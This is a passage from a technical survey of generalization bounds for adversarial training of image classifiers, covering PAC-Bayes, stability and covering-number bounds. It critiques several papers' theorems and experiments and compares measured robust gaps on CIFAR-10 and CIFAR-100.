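The number $G$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. For PGM, each step can amplify the difference between the two attacks, so the factor becomes a geometric series:

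$$C_{\mathrm{PGM}}=\frac{\alpha G}\kappa\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{2\alpha G}\kappa\Big)^t.$$

A network with five layers of spectral norm 1 has $G=5$. On CIFAR-10, Farnia and colleagues used ε = 2.44, 15 steps and α = 2ε/15. The gradient's norm in such a network is at most 1, so κ is at most 1. With these settings, the factor $1+C$ is 13 for FGM and about 35 million for PGM, even with κ = 1. Adding steps can make the bound grow exponentially, although the steps still approximate the same worst-case attack.

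For WRM, $C=G/(\lambda-G)$, which does not depend on κ. But the theorem requires $G<\lambda$, and λ was about 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Five layers with equal spectral norms would then each need a norm below about 0.6, whereas the norm limit that worked best for one PGM-trained network was 1.6.

The guarantee covers only the attack it was derived for, and like the FGSM bound of Gao and Wang, it doesn't limit the robust risk. The paper reports that limiting the spectral norms made the FGM and PGM bounds about $10^5$ times smaller, but it gives no value for any of the bounds, so it's unclear whether they were below 1. It also plots the gradient lengths on training images as support for the κ condition, but the theorem requires that condition at every point near every possible input.

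The training method that the bounds suggest, spectral normalisation, has better support. After each update, it rescales any layer whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. On CIFAR-10 with PGM, it raised test accuracy under attack from 50% to 62% for the image network AlexNet, while training accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. For Inception and ResNet, test accuracy rose by five and six points and training accuracy rose from 99% to 100%, so a worse fit to the training data cannot explain the smaller gap between training and test accuracy. In a comparison on AlexNet, spectral normalisation reached 60% validation accuracy, against 55% for weight decay, 54% for batch normalisation and 52% for dropout. The comparison is somewhat biased towards spectral normalisation, because Farnia and colleagues tuned its limit but show only one setting of each alternative.

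### A bound for the true robust loss

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removes the bound's dependence on the attack. Farnia and colleagues had required every score to stay nearly the same when a change in the weights moves the attacked input, but even a tiny change can break this requirement. Suppose the right class has score $1+x-|x|$, the wrong class has score $x$, and the attacker may move the input 0 by up to 0.5. The margin is $1-|x|$, which is smallest at both −0.5 and 0.5. A tiny change in the weights can make the margin slightly smaller at 0.5 and switch the attack from −0.5 to 0.5. Both scores then rise by about 1, but the worst-case margin hardly changes.

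The step from random weights to a single network needs only the margins to be stable. Let $M_w(x)$ be the smallest difference between the scores of two given classes over $B(x)$. By the same comparison that the covering proofs use, $M_{w+u}(x)$ and $M_w(x)$ differ by no more than the ordinary score differences do at one of the two attacked inputs. The input is then the same for both networks, and its norm is at most $B+\varepsilon$, so the estimate for ordinary networks applies:

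$$|M_{w+u}(x)-M_w(x)|\le2e\,(B+\varepsilon)\prod_ls_l\,\sum_l\frac{\|U_l\|}{s_l}.$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged. For a ReLU network under an ℓ2 attack,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le\hat R_{\mathrm{rob},\gamma}(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\Big[\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2m\ln(Lm)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta\Big]}\right),$$

where $\hat R_{\mathrm{rob},\gamma}$ is the fraction of training examples with a worst-case margin of at most γ. There is no κ and no requirement of smoothness, and at ε = 0 the formula is the standard one. For perturbation sets other than balls, the largest norm of an attacked input replaces $B+\varepsilon$. For a simple residual network, in which each layer adds its input to its output, $s_l+1$ replaces $s_l$.

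In dense networks, this bound can be smaller than the covering bound of Xiao and Sun. For the Gaussian layer with 500 units from the section on covering numbers, the ratio of summed absolute weights to spectral norm was about 4,500, while the corresponding quantity here, $\sqrt m\,\|W_l\|_F/s_l$, is about 250. Both bounds are far too large to be useful for real networks, as the values that Xiao, Sun and Luo computed for VGG-19 show.

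| Data | Training and gap | Measured gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ |
| MNIST | robust | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ |
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | robust | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

On each dataset, the adversarially trained network has the larger gap and the larger bound. Xiao, Sun and Luo therefore suggest that a larger Φ, relative to the margin, probably contributes to the robust gap. Comparing datasets weakens this explanation. The robust gap on MNIST and the standard gap on CIFAR-10 are almost equal, but their bounds differ by a factor of about 40,000. The standard gap on CIFAR-100 is less than half the robust gap on CIFAR-10, but its bound is larger. Φ also cannot explain why a single adversarially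 trained network has a much larger robust gap than ordinary gap.

Converting a PAC-Bayes bound into one for a single network loosens it, and a bound for networks with random weights doesn't need this step. Xiao, Sun and Luo cite a 2023 paper by Mustafa and colleagues that gives a non-vacuous bound for such networks.

### Correlated weight noise

The proofs above add independent noise to every weight. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, extend the bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo to correlated noise. If $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, the extension changes the bound in two ways. It adds $-\sum_l\ln\det R_l$ under the square root, and it replaces the factor $L^2m$, up to logarithms, by

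$$\Big(\sum_l\|R_l^c\|^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|^{1/2}\Big)^2,$$

where $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ describe the correlations between the columns and between the rows of the noise matrix.

Neither change can make the bound smaller. The determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when there is no correlation. For an $m\times m$ layer, $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ have diagonal entries equal to $m$, so their spectral norms are at least $m$, and independent noise attains this minimum. At best, the theorem therefore gives the bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo, up to constants and logarithms. The noise is part of the proof, and we can choose independent noise for any network, so the theorem gives no reason to train a network differently.

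Jin and colleagues instead treat the correlations as a property of the trained network and estimate them from the second derivatives of the loss. They use this estimate to derive a penalty, which they add to adversarial training. To simplify the penalty, they replace the determinant and the spectral norms with the sum of squared correlations, then keep only the part of the estimate that comes from the units' outputs. In the experiments, they apply the penalty only to the last layer. It discourages any relationship between two units feeding this layer that remains after accounting for the other units. The penalty lengthens training by about 20%.

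The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks. The gap is the difference between the two PGD columns.

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD | Gap | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |

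With a weight of 0.1, the penalty improved robust test accuracy, but the gain under AutoAttack was only about half the gain under PGD. A weight of 0.3 gave the smallest gap but lower accuracy under AutoAttack than training without the penalty. The method also improved two vision transformers by 0.6 to 3.4 points under AutoAttack. When it was added to models already trained with a million generated images, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

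Jin and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the measured correlations, but they did not evaluate the bound. Their experiments therefore support the penalty as a training method but do not test the theorem.

### Sampled perturbations

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, obtain bounds below 1 by replacing the worst perturbation with random ones. They study weighted majority votes for problems with two classes. The averaged risk is the probability that the vote is wrong after one perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of $k$ such draws makes it wrong. For perturbations inside the permitted set,

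$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}\le R_{\mathrm{max},k}\le R_{\mathrm{rob}}.$$

An upper limit on either of the first two risks therefore sets no upper limit on the robust risk.

In the one-dimensional example from the first section, with uniform perturbations of up to 0.5, the averaged risk is 0.0625, the averaged-max risk for 100 draws is 0.245, and the robust risk is 0.25. Sampling approximates the robust risk much less well in high dimensions. For a linear classifier with equal weights on 784 pixels, the most damaging of 100 uniform perturbations reduces the margin only about 5% as much as the worst ℓ∞ attack does.

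Viallard and colleagues also prove that the robust risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the sampled examples and the worst-case ones. When the two have no values in common, as with images that have finitely many pixel values and continuous noise, this distance is 1 and the inequality is vacuous.

The averaged risk has a PAC-Bayes bound of the usual form. If the vote is wrong, voters with at least half the total weight are wrong, so the risk of the vote is at most twice the average risk of the voters. The bound does not depend on the number of perturbations per example, because perturbations drawn for the same example are not independent evidence. For the averaged-max risk, the training term evaluates each voter on the drawn perturbation that is worst for that voter.

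The experiments used decision trees on six two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Viallard and colleagues learned the trees and the prior from about 7,000 examples, then learned the posterior and computed the bound from 5,000 others. To make the sampled perturbations stronger, they ran PGD against the prior's vote and added small uniform noise. The guarantee therefore covers attacks computed for the prior's vote, but a real attacker could target the final vote. The table gives results for telling 1s from 7s under an ℓ2 attack of radius 1, using trees that output only +1 or −1.

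| Training | Sampled risk | Test value | Bound | Error under ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | averaged | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| no attack | worst of 100 | 32.5% | 68.4% | 31.5% |
| noisy PGD | averaged | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| noisy PGD | worst of 100 | 2.5% | 13.7% | 2.8% |

These bounds are non-vacuous, but with trees that output any value between −1 and 1, a looser version of the averaged-max bound, which is easier to optimise, reached 1.67. Viallard and colleagues say their bounds also guarantee the classical robust risk, because the error under PGD was always below them, but this shows only that the bounds held against PGD. In the first two rows, the sampled perturbations caused more errors than PGD did, so PGD missed some successful attacks, unless the added noise pushed some inputs just outside the permitted ball.

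The bounds are small in large part because the prior came from a trained model. That model was not trained on the remaining 5,000 examples, so Hoeffding's inequality would have bounded the risk of its vote under the same sampled attack by its error rate on those examples plus 1.7 percentage points.

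## Stability bounds, which depend on the training algorithm

Stability bounds depend on the training procedure, unlike PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on the trained weights regardless of how they were obtained. If replacing any one training example hardly changes the trained model, the model performs almost as well on new examples as on the training examples. For adversarial training, the known bounds contain either a term that does not shrink with more data or a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of training steps.

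### Replacing one training example

Let $A(S)$ be the weights that a training algorithm produces from the sample $S$. The algorithm is ρ-uniformly stable if, for any samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any test example $z$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(A(S);z)-\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(A(S');z)\big]\le\rho,$$

where the average is over the algorithm's random choices. The expected robust gap is then at most ρ.

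This bound follows from comparing two models. The first is trained on $n$ randomly drawn examples, and the second on the same examples with $z_i$ replaced by a spare draw $z'$. The first model was not trained on $z'$, so its average loss on $z'$ is its risk. The second model's average loss on $z'$ equals the first model's average loss on $z_i$, because each is a model's loss on one of its own training examples. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on $z'$, which is at most ρ.

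An attacker does not always make an algorithm less stable. Suppose an algorithm outputs the average $w$ of $n$ training numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss on a number $z$ is $|w-z|$. Replacing one training number moves $w$ by at most $1/n$, so ρ is $1/n$. If the attacker can shift $z$ by up to ε, the robust loss is $|w-z|+\varepsilon$, and ρ is still $1/n$.

Hardt, Recht and Singer proved the standard result for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in 2016. At step $t$, SGD picks a random training example and moves the weights by $\alpha_t$ times the gradient of its loss. The theorem assumes that, as a function of the weights, each example's loss is convex, changes at most $G$ times as fast as the weights, and has a gradient that changes at most β times as fast as the weights. The last condition is called smoothness. If every step size is at most $2/\beta$, the expected gap after $T$ steps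 is at most

$$\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

The proof compares runs of SGD on $S$ and $S'$ that use the same random choices. At each step, both runs pick the same example with probability $1-1/n$, and the update doesn't move their weights further apart because the loss is smooth and convex. With probability $1/n$, they pick the example that differs, and the distance between the weights grows by at most $2\alpha_tG$. Summing over the steps bounds the expected distance between the final weights, and multiplying this bound by $G$ bounds the expected difference in loss.

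### How the maximum destroys smoothness

Taking the maximum over perturbations can put a kink in a smooth loss. Consider a model with one weight $w$, the squared loss $(wx-y)^2$, and a training example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. An attacker with ε = 0.5 lowers $x$ to 0.5 when $w$ is between 0 and 1, and raises it to 1.5 when $w$ is above 1. The robust loss is

$$\big(|w-1|+0.5\,|w|\big)^2.$$

Its slope jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 at $w=1$, which is also where the loss is smallest, so training heads straight for the kink.

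Suppose two runs have reached 0.99 and 1.01. A step of size 0.1 on the ordinary loss reduces the distance between them from 0.02 to 0.016. The same step on the robust loss moves them to about 1.04 and 0.86, which increases the distance to 0.185. The distance grows because the attacker altered the same training example in opposite directions for the two runs.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, describe where the robust loss has kinks in linear regression. Under an ℓ2 attack, it has kinks only where all the weights are zero or the prediction is exactly right. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it also has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, because $\|w\|_1$ has one there.

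The kinks disappear if the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The best attack then changes gradually as the weights change. Under this assumption, which Farnia and Ozdaglar make in *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020), the standard bound applies to adversarial training. But the assumption fails even for linear classifiers with the logistic loss, which is convex in the input.

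### The extra term

Xing and colleagues dropped smoothness and used an existing result for SGD on convex losses with kinks. With a constant step size α and weights confined to a ball, the expected distance between the two runs is at most of order

$$G\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{G\alpha T}{n}.$$

The first term is new and does not shrink as $n$ grows. Xing and colleagues also construct a smooth convex loss and an attack for which the distance is of order $\alpha\sqrt T+\alpha T/n$ when $T\ge n$. Both terms fall like $1/\sqrt n$ if $T=n^2$ and $\alpha=n^{-3/2}$, but on CIFAR-10 this would require 50,000 passes through the data at a step size of about $9\times10^{-8}$. They call such a choice impractical.

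Their extra term does not contain ε, so the bound is the same for a negligible attack as for a strong one. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) makes the term depend on ε by also assuming that the weight gradient changes at most $H$ times as fast as the input, measured in the attack norm. When both runs pick the same example, their altered inputs are each within ε of the original, so they are within 2ε of each other. The step can therefore push the runs' weights apart by at most $2\alpha_tH\varepsilon$. The table gives the resulting bounds on the expected gap.

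| Robust loss as a function of the weights | Step sizes | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| convex | at most $1/\beta$ | $2G\big(H\varepsilon+\frac Gn\big)\sum_t\alpha_t$ |
| strongly convex, with curvature at least μ | at most $1/\beta$ | $\frac{2G}{\mu}\big(H\varepsilon+\frac Gn\big)$ |
| not convex, with values between 0 and $B$ | at most $1/(\beta t)$ | $\frac{B\beta+2G(G+H\varepsilon n)T}{\beta(n-1)}$ |

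When ε = 0, the convex bound is the standard one. The attack doubles the bound when $H\varepsilon=G/n$, so with 50,000 examples even a very small ε is enough to double it, unless $H$ is very small compared with $G$. For a fixed number of passes through the data, $T$ is proportional to $n$, so the attack term grows with the amount of data.

The convex bound grows linearly with $T$ for a constant step size, while Xing and colleagues' bound grows like $\sqrt T$. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, one example at a time, takes ten million steps. After that many steps, the linear term is smaller only if $H\varepsilon$ is below about $G/6{,}000$, ignoring the constant in the $\sqrt T$ bound.

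For an exact attack, Xiao and colleagues' own inequalities imply a better result. Let $\eta=2H\varepsilon$, and let $s$ be the length of the difference between the two runs' gradients on a shared example. For a convex loss, any part of $s$ beyond η helps to pull the runs together, and the squared distance between them rises by at most

$$\alpha^2\big(s^2-2\max(s-\eta,0)^2\big)\le2\alpha^2\eta^2.$$

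Over $T$ steps, shared examples therefore add at most $2\sqrt2\,\alpha H\varepsilon\sqrt T$ to the distance. This matches, up to a constant, the lower bound of order $\alpha\eta\sqrt T$ that Xiao and colleagues prove for a specially constructed loss.

The distance between two training runs can grow linearly with the number of steps when the attack is inexact. For the loss $wx$ at $x=0$, the exact attack moves $x$ by ε in the direction of the sign of $w$, and training then pulls $w$ towards zero. If the attack moves $x$ the wrong way, training pushes $w$ away from zero, so two runs with $w$ on opposite sides of zero move apart by $2\alpha\varepsilon$ at every step. Xing and colleagues' bound for inexact attacks likewise has a term proportional to the attack error times the sum of the step sizes. The bound gives a theoretical reason to prefer accurate attacks during training.

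### Does the extra term explain robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting is the pattern in which robust accuracy starts to fall on test data while it still rises on training data. Xiao and colleagues explain it by adding a bound on the optimisation error to the convex bound. If $D$ is the initial distance to the best weights, the total is smallest after

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2GH\varepsilon+2G^2/n}}$$

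steps. Beyond that point the attack term takes over, so stopping early should help. Using the average of all the weights visited during training, instead of the final ones, halves the bound on the gap.

To test this, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a constant step size of 0.01 and attack radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound suggests. They describe the decline as close to linear in $T$ for the smallest radius and closer to $\sqrt T$ for large radii.

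Their experiments with a varying step size fit the theory less well. The step size was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100. By then, the sum of the step sizes had reached 95% of its final value, so the convex bound on the gap had almost stopped growing when overfitting began. This doesn't violate the bound, because the gap can be smaller than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't explain why overfitting began at that point.

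The theory also does not show that the gap must stay above zero as $n$ grows. The lower bounds concern the distance between weights, and two distant weight vectors can have nearly the same risk. For networks of fixed size with bounded weights, the covering bounds from earlier tend to zero as $n$ grows, however long training lasts, so the robust gap must also tend to zero even if the weights stay unstable.

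### The expansiveness of an attack

Xiao and colleagues' argument uses only the fact that the attacker stays inside the perturbation set. Tian and Mao object that it therefore gives the same bound for every attack of a given radius, although training with different attacks produces very different generalization gaps. They measure how fast the altered input moves when the weights change (*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, 2025).

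Let $\pi(x;w)$ be the input that a training attack produces from $x$ when the weights are $w$. For $c\ge0$, the $c$-expansiveness of the attack is

$$q_c(\pi)=\sup_{x,y}\ \sup_{\|w-w'\|_2>c}\frac{\|\pi(x;w)-\pi(x;w')\|_2}{\|w-w'\|_2}.$$

In the one-weight example, the altered input jumps by 1 at $w=1$, so $q_0$ is infinite. Ignoring weights less than 0.02 apart reduces the expansiveness to at most 50.

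When both runs pick the same example, the difference between their altered inputs is now at most $q_c(\pi)$ times the distance between their weights. This difference feeds back into the weights at the next step. With step sizes of at most $1/\beta$, the expected distance after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2G}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^T\Big(a+\frac{q_c(\pi)H}{\beta}\Big)^t,$$

where $H$ now uses Euclidean distance. Here $a=2$ in general, $a=1$ if the ordinary loss is convex in the weights, and $a=1-\mu/(2\beta)$ if it is strongly convex.

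The whole bound is multiplied by $1/n$, so for fixed $T$ and fixed expansiveness it goes to zero as $n$ grows. But it grows exponentially in $T$, and without convexity the repeated factor is at least 2. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, 16 steps are enough to cancel the $1/n$ factor, because $2^{16}$ exceeds $n$. A single epoch with batches of 128 takes 391 steps. The proof also sets $c$ to the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs during training. If this distance shrinks as $n$ grows, $q_c(\pi)$ can rise, and the bound may fall more slowly than $1/n$.

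The attack used to measure performance, $J$, can differ from the training attack. If $G_x$ limits how fast the loss changes with the input and $\Delta_w$ is the largest expected distance between the two runs' final weights, the gap under $J$ is at most

$$\big(G+q_c(J)\,G_x\big)\Delta_w+2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,G_x\Pr[\text{the runs end less than }c\text{ apart}].$$

Here $c$ can be any nonnegative number. For PGD with the sign function, Tian and Mao obtain a bound that tends to a constant of up to $2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,G_x$ instead of zero, which they interpret as an intrinsic difficulty of generalization. But the second term is unnecessary for the true robust loss. Xiao and colleagues prove that the maximum loss over perturbations changes at most $G$ times as fast as the weights, even if the best attack changes abruptly, so the robust gap is at most $G\Delta_w$. If PGD always comes within $\Delta$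 of the maximum loss, the gap under PGD is at most $G\Delta_w+\Delta$. The expansiveness of the training attack still matters because it affects $\Delta_w$.

### Why Tian and Mao blame the sign function

Like FGSM, each step of PGD under an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each coordinate's gradient, so the step jumps when a tiny gradient changes sign. Replacing the sign with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $g$ is the gradient, smooths the jump. A gradient of 0.001 produces about 1% of a full step when γ = 10 and practically a full step when γ = 100,000. Tian and Mao prove an upper bound on the expansiveness of PGD that grows with γ, up to a cap of $2\varepsilon\sqrt d/c$.

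They trained networks with γ between 1 and 100,000 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The attack radius was 8/255, and each attack took ten steps, of size 2/255 on the two CIFAR datasets. Training lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. They measured error on the original images, on images perturbed by the training attack, and on images perturbed by ordinary PGD.

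Lower values of γ gave smaller gaps on all three measures. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with γ = 100,000 showed robust overfitting after epoch 100, and the one trained with γ = 10 did not. Using the raw gradient in place of its sign also kept the gaps small throughout training. But these networks remained highly vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their own training images.

This vulnerability suggests a simpler explanation for the small gaps. Ten raw-gradient steps of size 2/255 move a pixel value by the full 8/255 only if its gradient averages at least 0.4. If all 3072 values had gradients that large, moving them all by 8/255 would raise the loss by roughly 39. Most gradients in a reasonably robust network must be much smaller, so the raw-gradient attack hardly changes the image, and training with it is close to standard training. The gap under ordinary PGD is then small because the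 error is high on both training and test images, as with the VGG-19 network after standard training.

In another experiment, Tian and Mao replaced the sign with the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of fixed ℓp norm. With $p=\infty$ this direction is the sign of the gradient, with $p=2$ it is the gradient scaled to length 1, and with $p=1$ it changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient in absolute value. They adjusted the step sizes so that the ℓp balls of permitted steps had equal volume. On CIFAR-10, nearly all choices with $p\ge1.3$ gave generalization gaps above 30 percentage points, while the model trained with $p=1$ generalized well.

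Again the attacks differ greatly in strength. Starting from the original image, ten steps with $p=1$ can alter at most ten of the 3072 values, each by at most 8/255. Tian and Mao attribute the trend to a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the step direction, which rises with $p$. The constant itself does not rise with $p$. With $p=1$, the direction jumps whenever two coordinates tie for the largest gradient, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite even on the set of gradients where the sign function's constant is finite.

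A weak attack is also less expansive for any given $c>0$, because altered inputs that stay near the original stay near one another. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of expansiveness from that of strength. A better test would compare attacks that raise the training loss equally but differ in expansiveness. Such attacks may be hard to find, since the sign step is the worst possible attack on a linear classifier, and Tian and Mao found it the strongest of those they tried. They acknowledge that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalization.

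Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, reports related evidence without replacing the attack. He took networks from successive stages of adversarial training, altered the images to attack each one, and trained new networks on the altered images in the ordinary way. The new networks generalized less well when the images had been altered against later networks, and this decline accompanied a growing robust gap in the original training run. This supports the idea that the attack changes during training in a way that harms generalization, though both trends could have a common cause.

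### Making training more stable

Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and the input before computing each attack, so that training rarely lands on a kink. They prove that this improves stability for several linear models with Gaussian inputs. In a linear regression with ten inputs and 1,000 examples, they measured the change in the gradient between steps divided by the change in the weights. Noise reduced the 99.9th percentile of this ratio from 323 to below 250. They also report that noise can reduce the gap of deep networks on CIFAR-10.

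Standard adversarial training computes a complete attack before every weight update. Free adversarial training, originally a way to save computing time, updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) analyses the stability of both methods and argues that simultaneous updates can generalize better. In its experiments, free training could give a smaller generalization gap than standard training over a similar number of iterations. But a less complete attack during training may leave a higher robust training error.

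*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, from 2024, covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, without assumptions about the data distribution. If the network is wide enough, early stopping controls the bound for any initial weights. The paper improves the bound with the Moreau envelope, which replaces a loss $h(w)$ by

$$\min_u\Big\{h(u)+\frac{1}{2\tau}\|u-w\|_2^2\Big\}$$

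for some τ > 0. This rounds off kinks. For example, it turns $|w|$ into a parabola for $w$ between −τ and τ.

### The missing constants

Evaluating any of these bounds requires values of $G$, β and $H$ that hold for every weight vector training might reach. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, so no finite β exists for them. Even with smooth units, the gradient with respect to one layer's weights is proportional to the weights of other layers, so $G$ is finite only if the weights are bounded. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), by Wang, Liu and Gao, replaces the worst case over samples with an average over the data distribution, but the bound still has a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows.

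For logistic regression, we can estimate the constants. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex bound to several computers that each hold part of the data and repeatedly average their weights. In a test with ten computers, ten examples on each, and 200 input dimensions, the robust gap grew with ε and with the number of steps, as predicted.

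A typical input in that simulation has norm 20, so $G$ is about 20 and β is at least about 100. The theorem therefore requires a step size of at most 0.01, but the simulation used 0.03. Even at 0.01 and without an attack, the bound grows by 0.08 per step, so after nine steps it exceeds 0.69, the loss before training. The simulation thus supports the predicted trends but gives no evidence for the size of the bound.

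*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the non-convex bound to cross-entropy. The constant that replaces $2H\varepsilon$ stays positive when the attack radius is zero, so the bound does not reduce to the standard one. The paper's main empirical finding, from 222 trained models, is that training on random perturbations consistently gave smaller generalization gaps than adversarial training. This finding does not depend on the bound.

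*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) avoids these constants by computing stability directly. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found that the analytical constants give vacuous bounds even for small networks with ordinary training. Their method tracks ranges of possible weights through training to bound how far replacing one example could move the result, mostly with the interval calculations that also give the tree transform. It then checks how this bound changes when several examples differ, which extends the guarantee from the observed sample to the expected gap. The resulting generalization bounds are orders of magnitude smaller than other sound ones on problems from toy datasets to the final layer of a classifier built on a language model. For adversarial training, the ranges would also have to account for every altered input that the attack could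 produce at each step.

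## Why the bounds say little about trained deep networks

On CIFAR-10, a network can resist attack on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of new ones. A valid bound on this difference, the robust gap, must be at least as large as the gap, and it is informative only if it is below 1. Most of the bounds in the previous sections exceed 1 by many orders of magnitude, and several of their assumptions fail for the networks people train in practice.

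### Measured gaps

The best-known measurement of the gap between robust training and test accuracy is for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its robust test accuracy was 47%. Yin and colleagues reported a robust training accuracy of about 96%, and Xiao and colleagues reported nearly 100%, so the gap was about 50 percentage points.

Part of the gap between robust training and test error appears late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, documented robust overfitting on four image datasets, where robust test error typically reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose. Stopping at the lowest point matched the gains of virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training. A bound that depends only on the model class, the data and the attack has the same value at that point and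 at the end of training, so it must be large enough for the worse network.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures. It expands their earlier study of random perturbations and now covers 229 trained models. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for attacks of radius 8/255. The training and test accuracies are for 20 steps of PGD. TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP) are variants of adversarial training that penalise differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. The DeiT and ViT networks are vision transformers that started from pretrained weights.

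| Network | Weights | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | PGD | 74.5% | 49.5% | 25.0 | 46.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | TRADES | 69.3% | 53.2% | 16.1 | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | ALP | 62.5% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 48.4% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 million | PGD | 53.9% | 46.6% | 7.3 | 42.7% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | PGD | 80.5% | 44.7% | 35.8 | 42.6% |
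| ViT-Large | 307 million | PGD | 96.8% | 45.2% | 51.6 | 43.1% |

ViT-Large has about 60 times as many weights as DeiT-Tiny and a generalization gap seven times as large, yet the two are almost equally robust on new images. Nearly all of the extra gap comes from ViT-Large's higher accuracy on the training set. A theorem that explained the difference in gaps would explain how closely each network fits its training images, but not why both fail on more than half of the new ones.

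The gap also depends heavily on the details of training. Jin and colleagues measured 9.6 points for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training at the same radius, compared with 25.0 here. Xiao and colleagues report that better methods and extra data have raised robust test accuracy to about 60%, with about 80% on the training set. With larger networks trained on generated images, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported about 74% under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

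Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Xiao and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images. With standard training, this raised VGG-16's accuracy on unattacked images from 26% to 63%, while with adversarial training its robust accuracy rose only from 12% to 19%.

### Weight norms and the gap

Xiao and colleagues used 88 VGG networks to ask which part of their covering bound accounts for the robust gap. For each network, they computed the only part of the bound that training can change, which is the product of all the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin γ. They set γ to the 5th percentile of the training margins, which they measured on attacked images for the adversarially trained networks.

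The ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training than after standard training, mostly because of the norms. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, reduced both the norm product and the robust gap. Increasing it further for VGG-16 exposed the cost:

- The gap was smallest for weight decay between 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error kept rising.
- From 0.006 upwards, the margin γ was negative, so the network was failing on more than 5% of its attacked training images.
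- At 0.009, training and test error were both 90%, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes.

The smallest norm product in this series was $6.0\times10^{12}$, still about three times the value after standard training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the altered training images, so adversarial training leads to large weights that generalize badly. They describe this as a hypothesis that needs larger experiments.

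A correlation of this kind does not make a bound tight, since multiplying the bound by a million would leave the correlation unchanged. The authors acknowledge that the bounds exceed $10^9$ for these networks, but they plot only the norm products. For VGG-16 with about 15 million weights, the remaining factors multiply the ratio by roughly 200,000. If we treat the convolutions as ordinary matrices and take a margin of 8, near the top of the measured range, the smallest norm product gives a bound above $10^{17}$.

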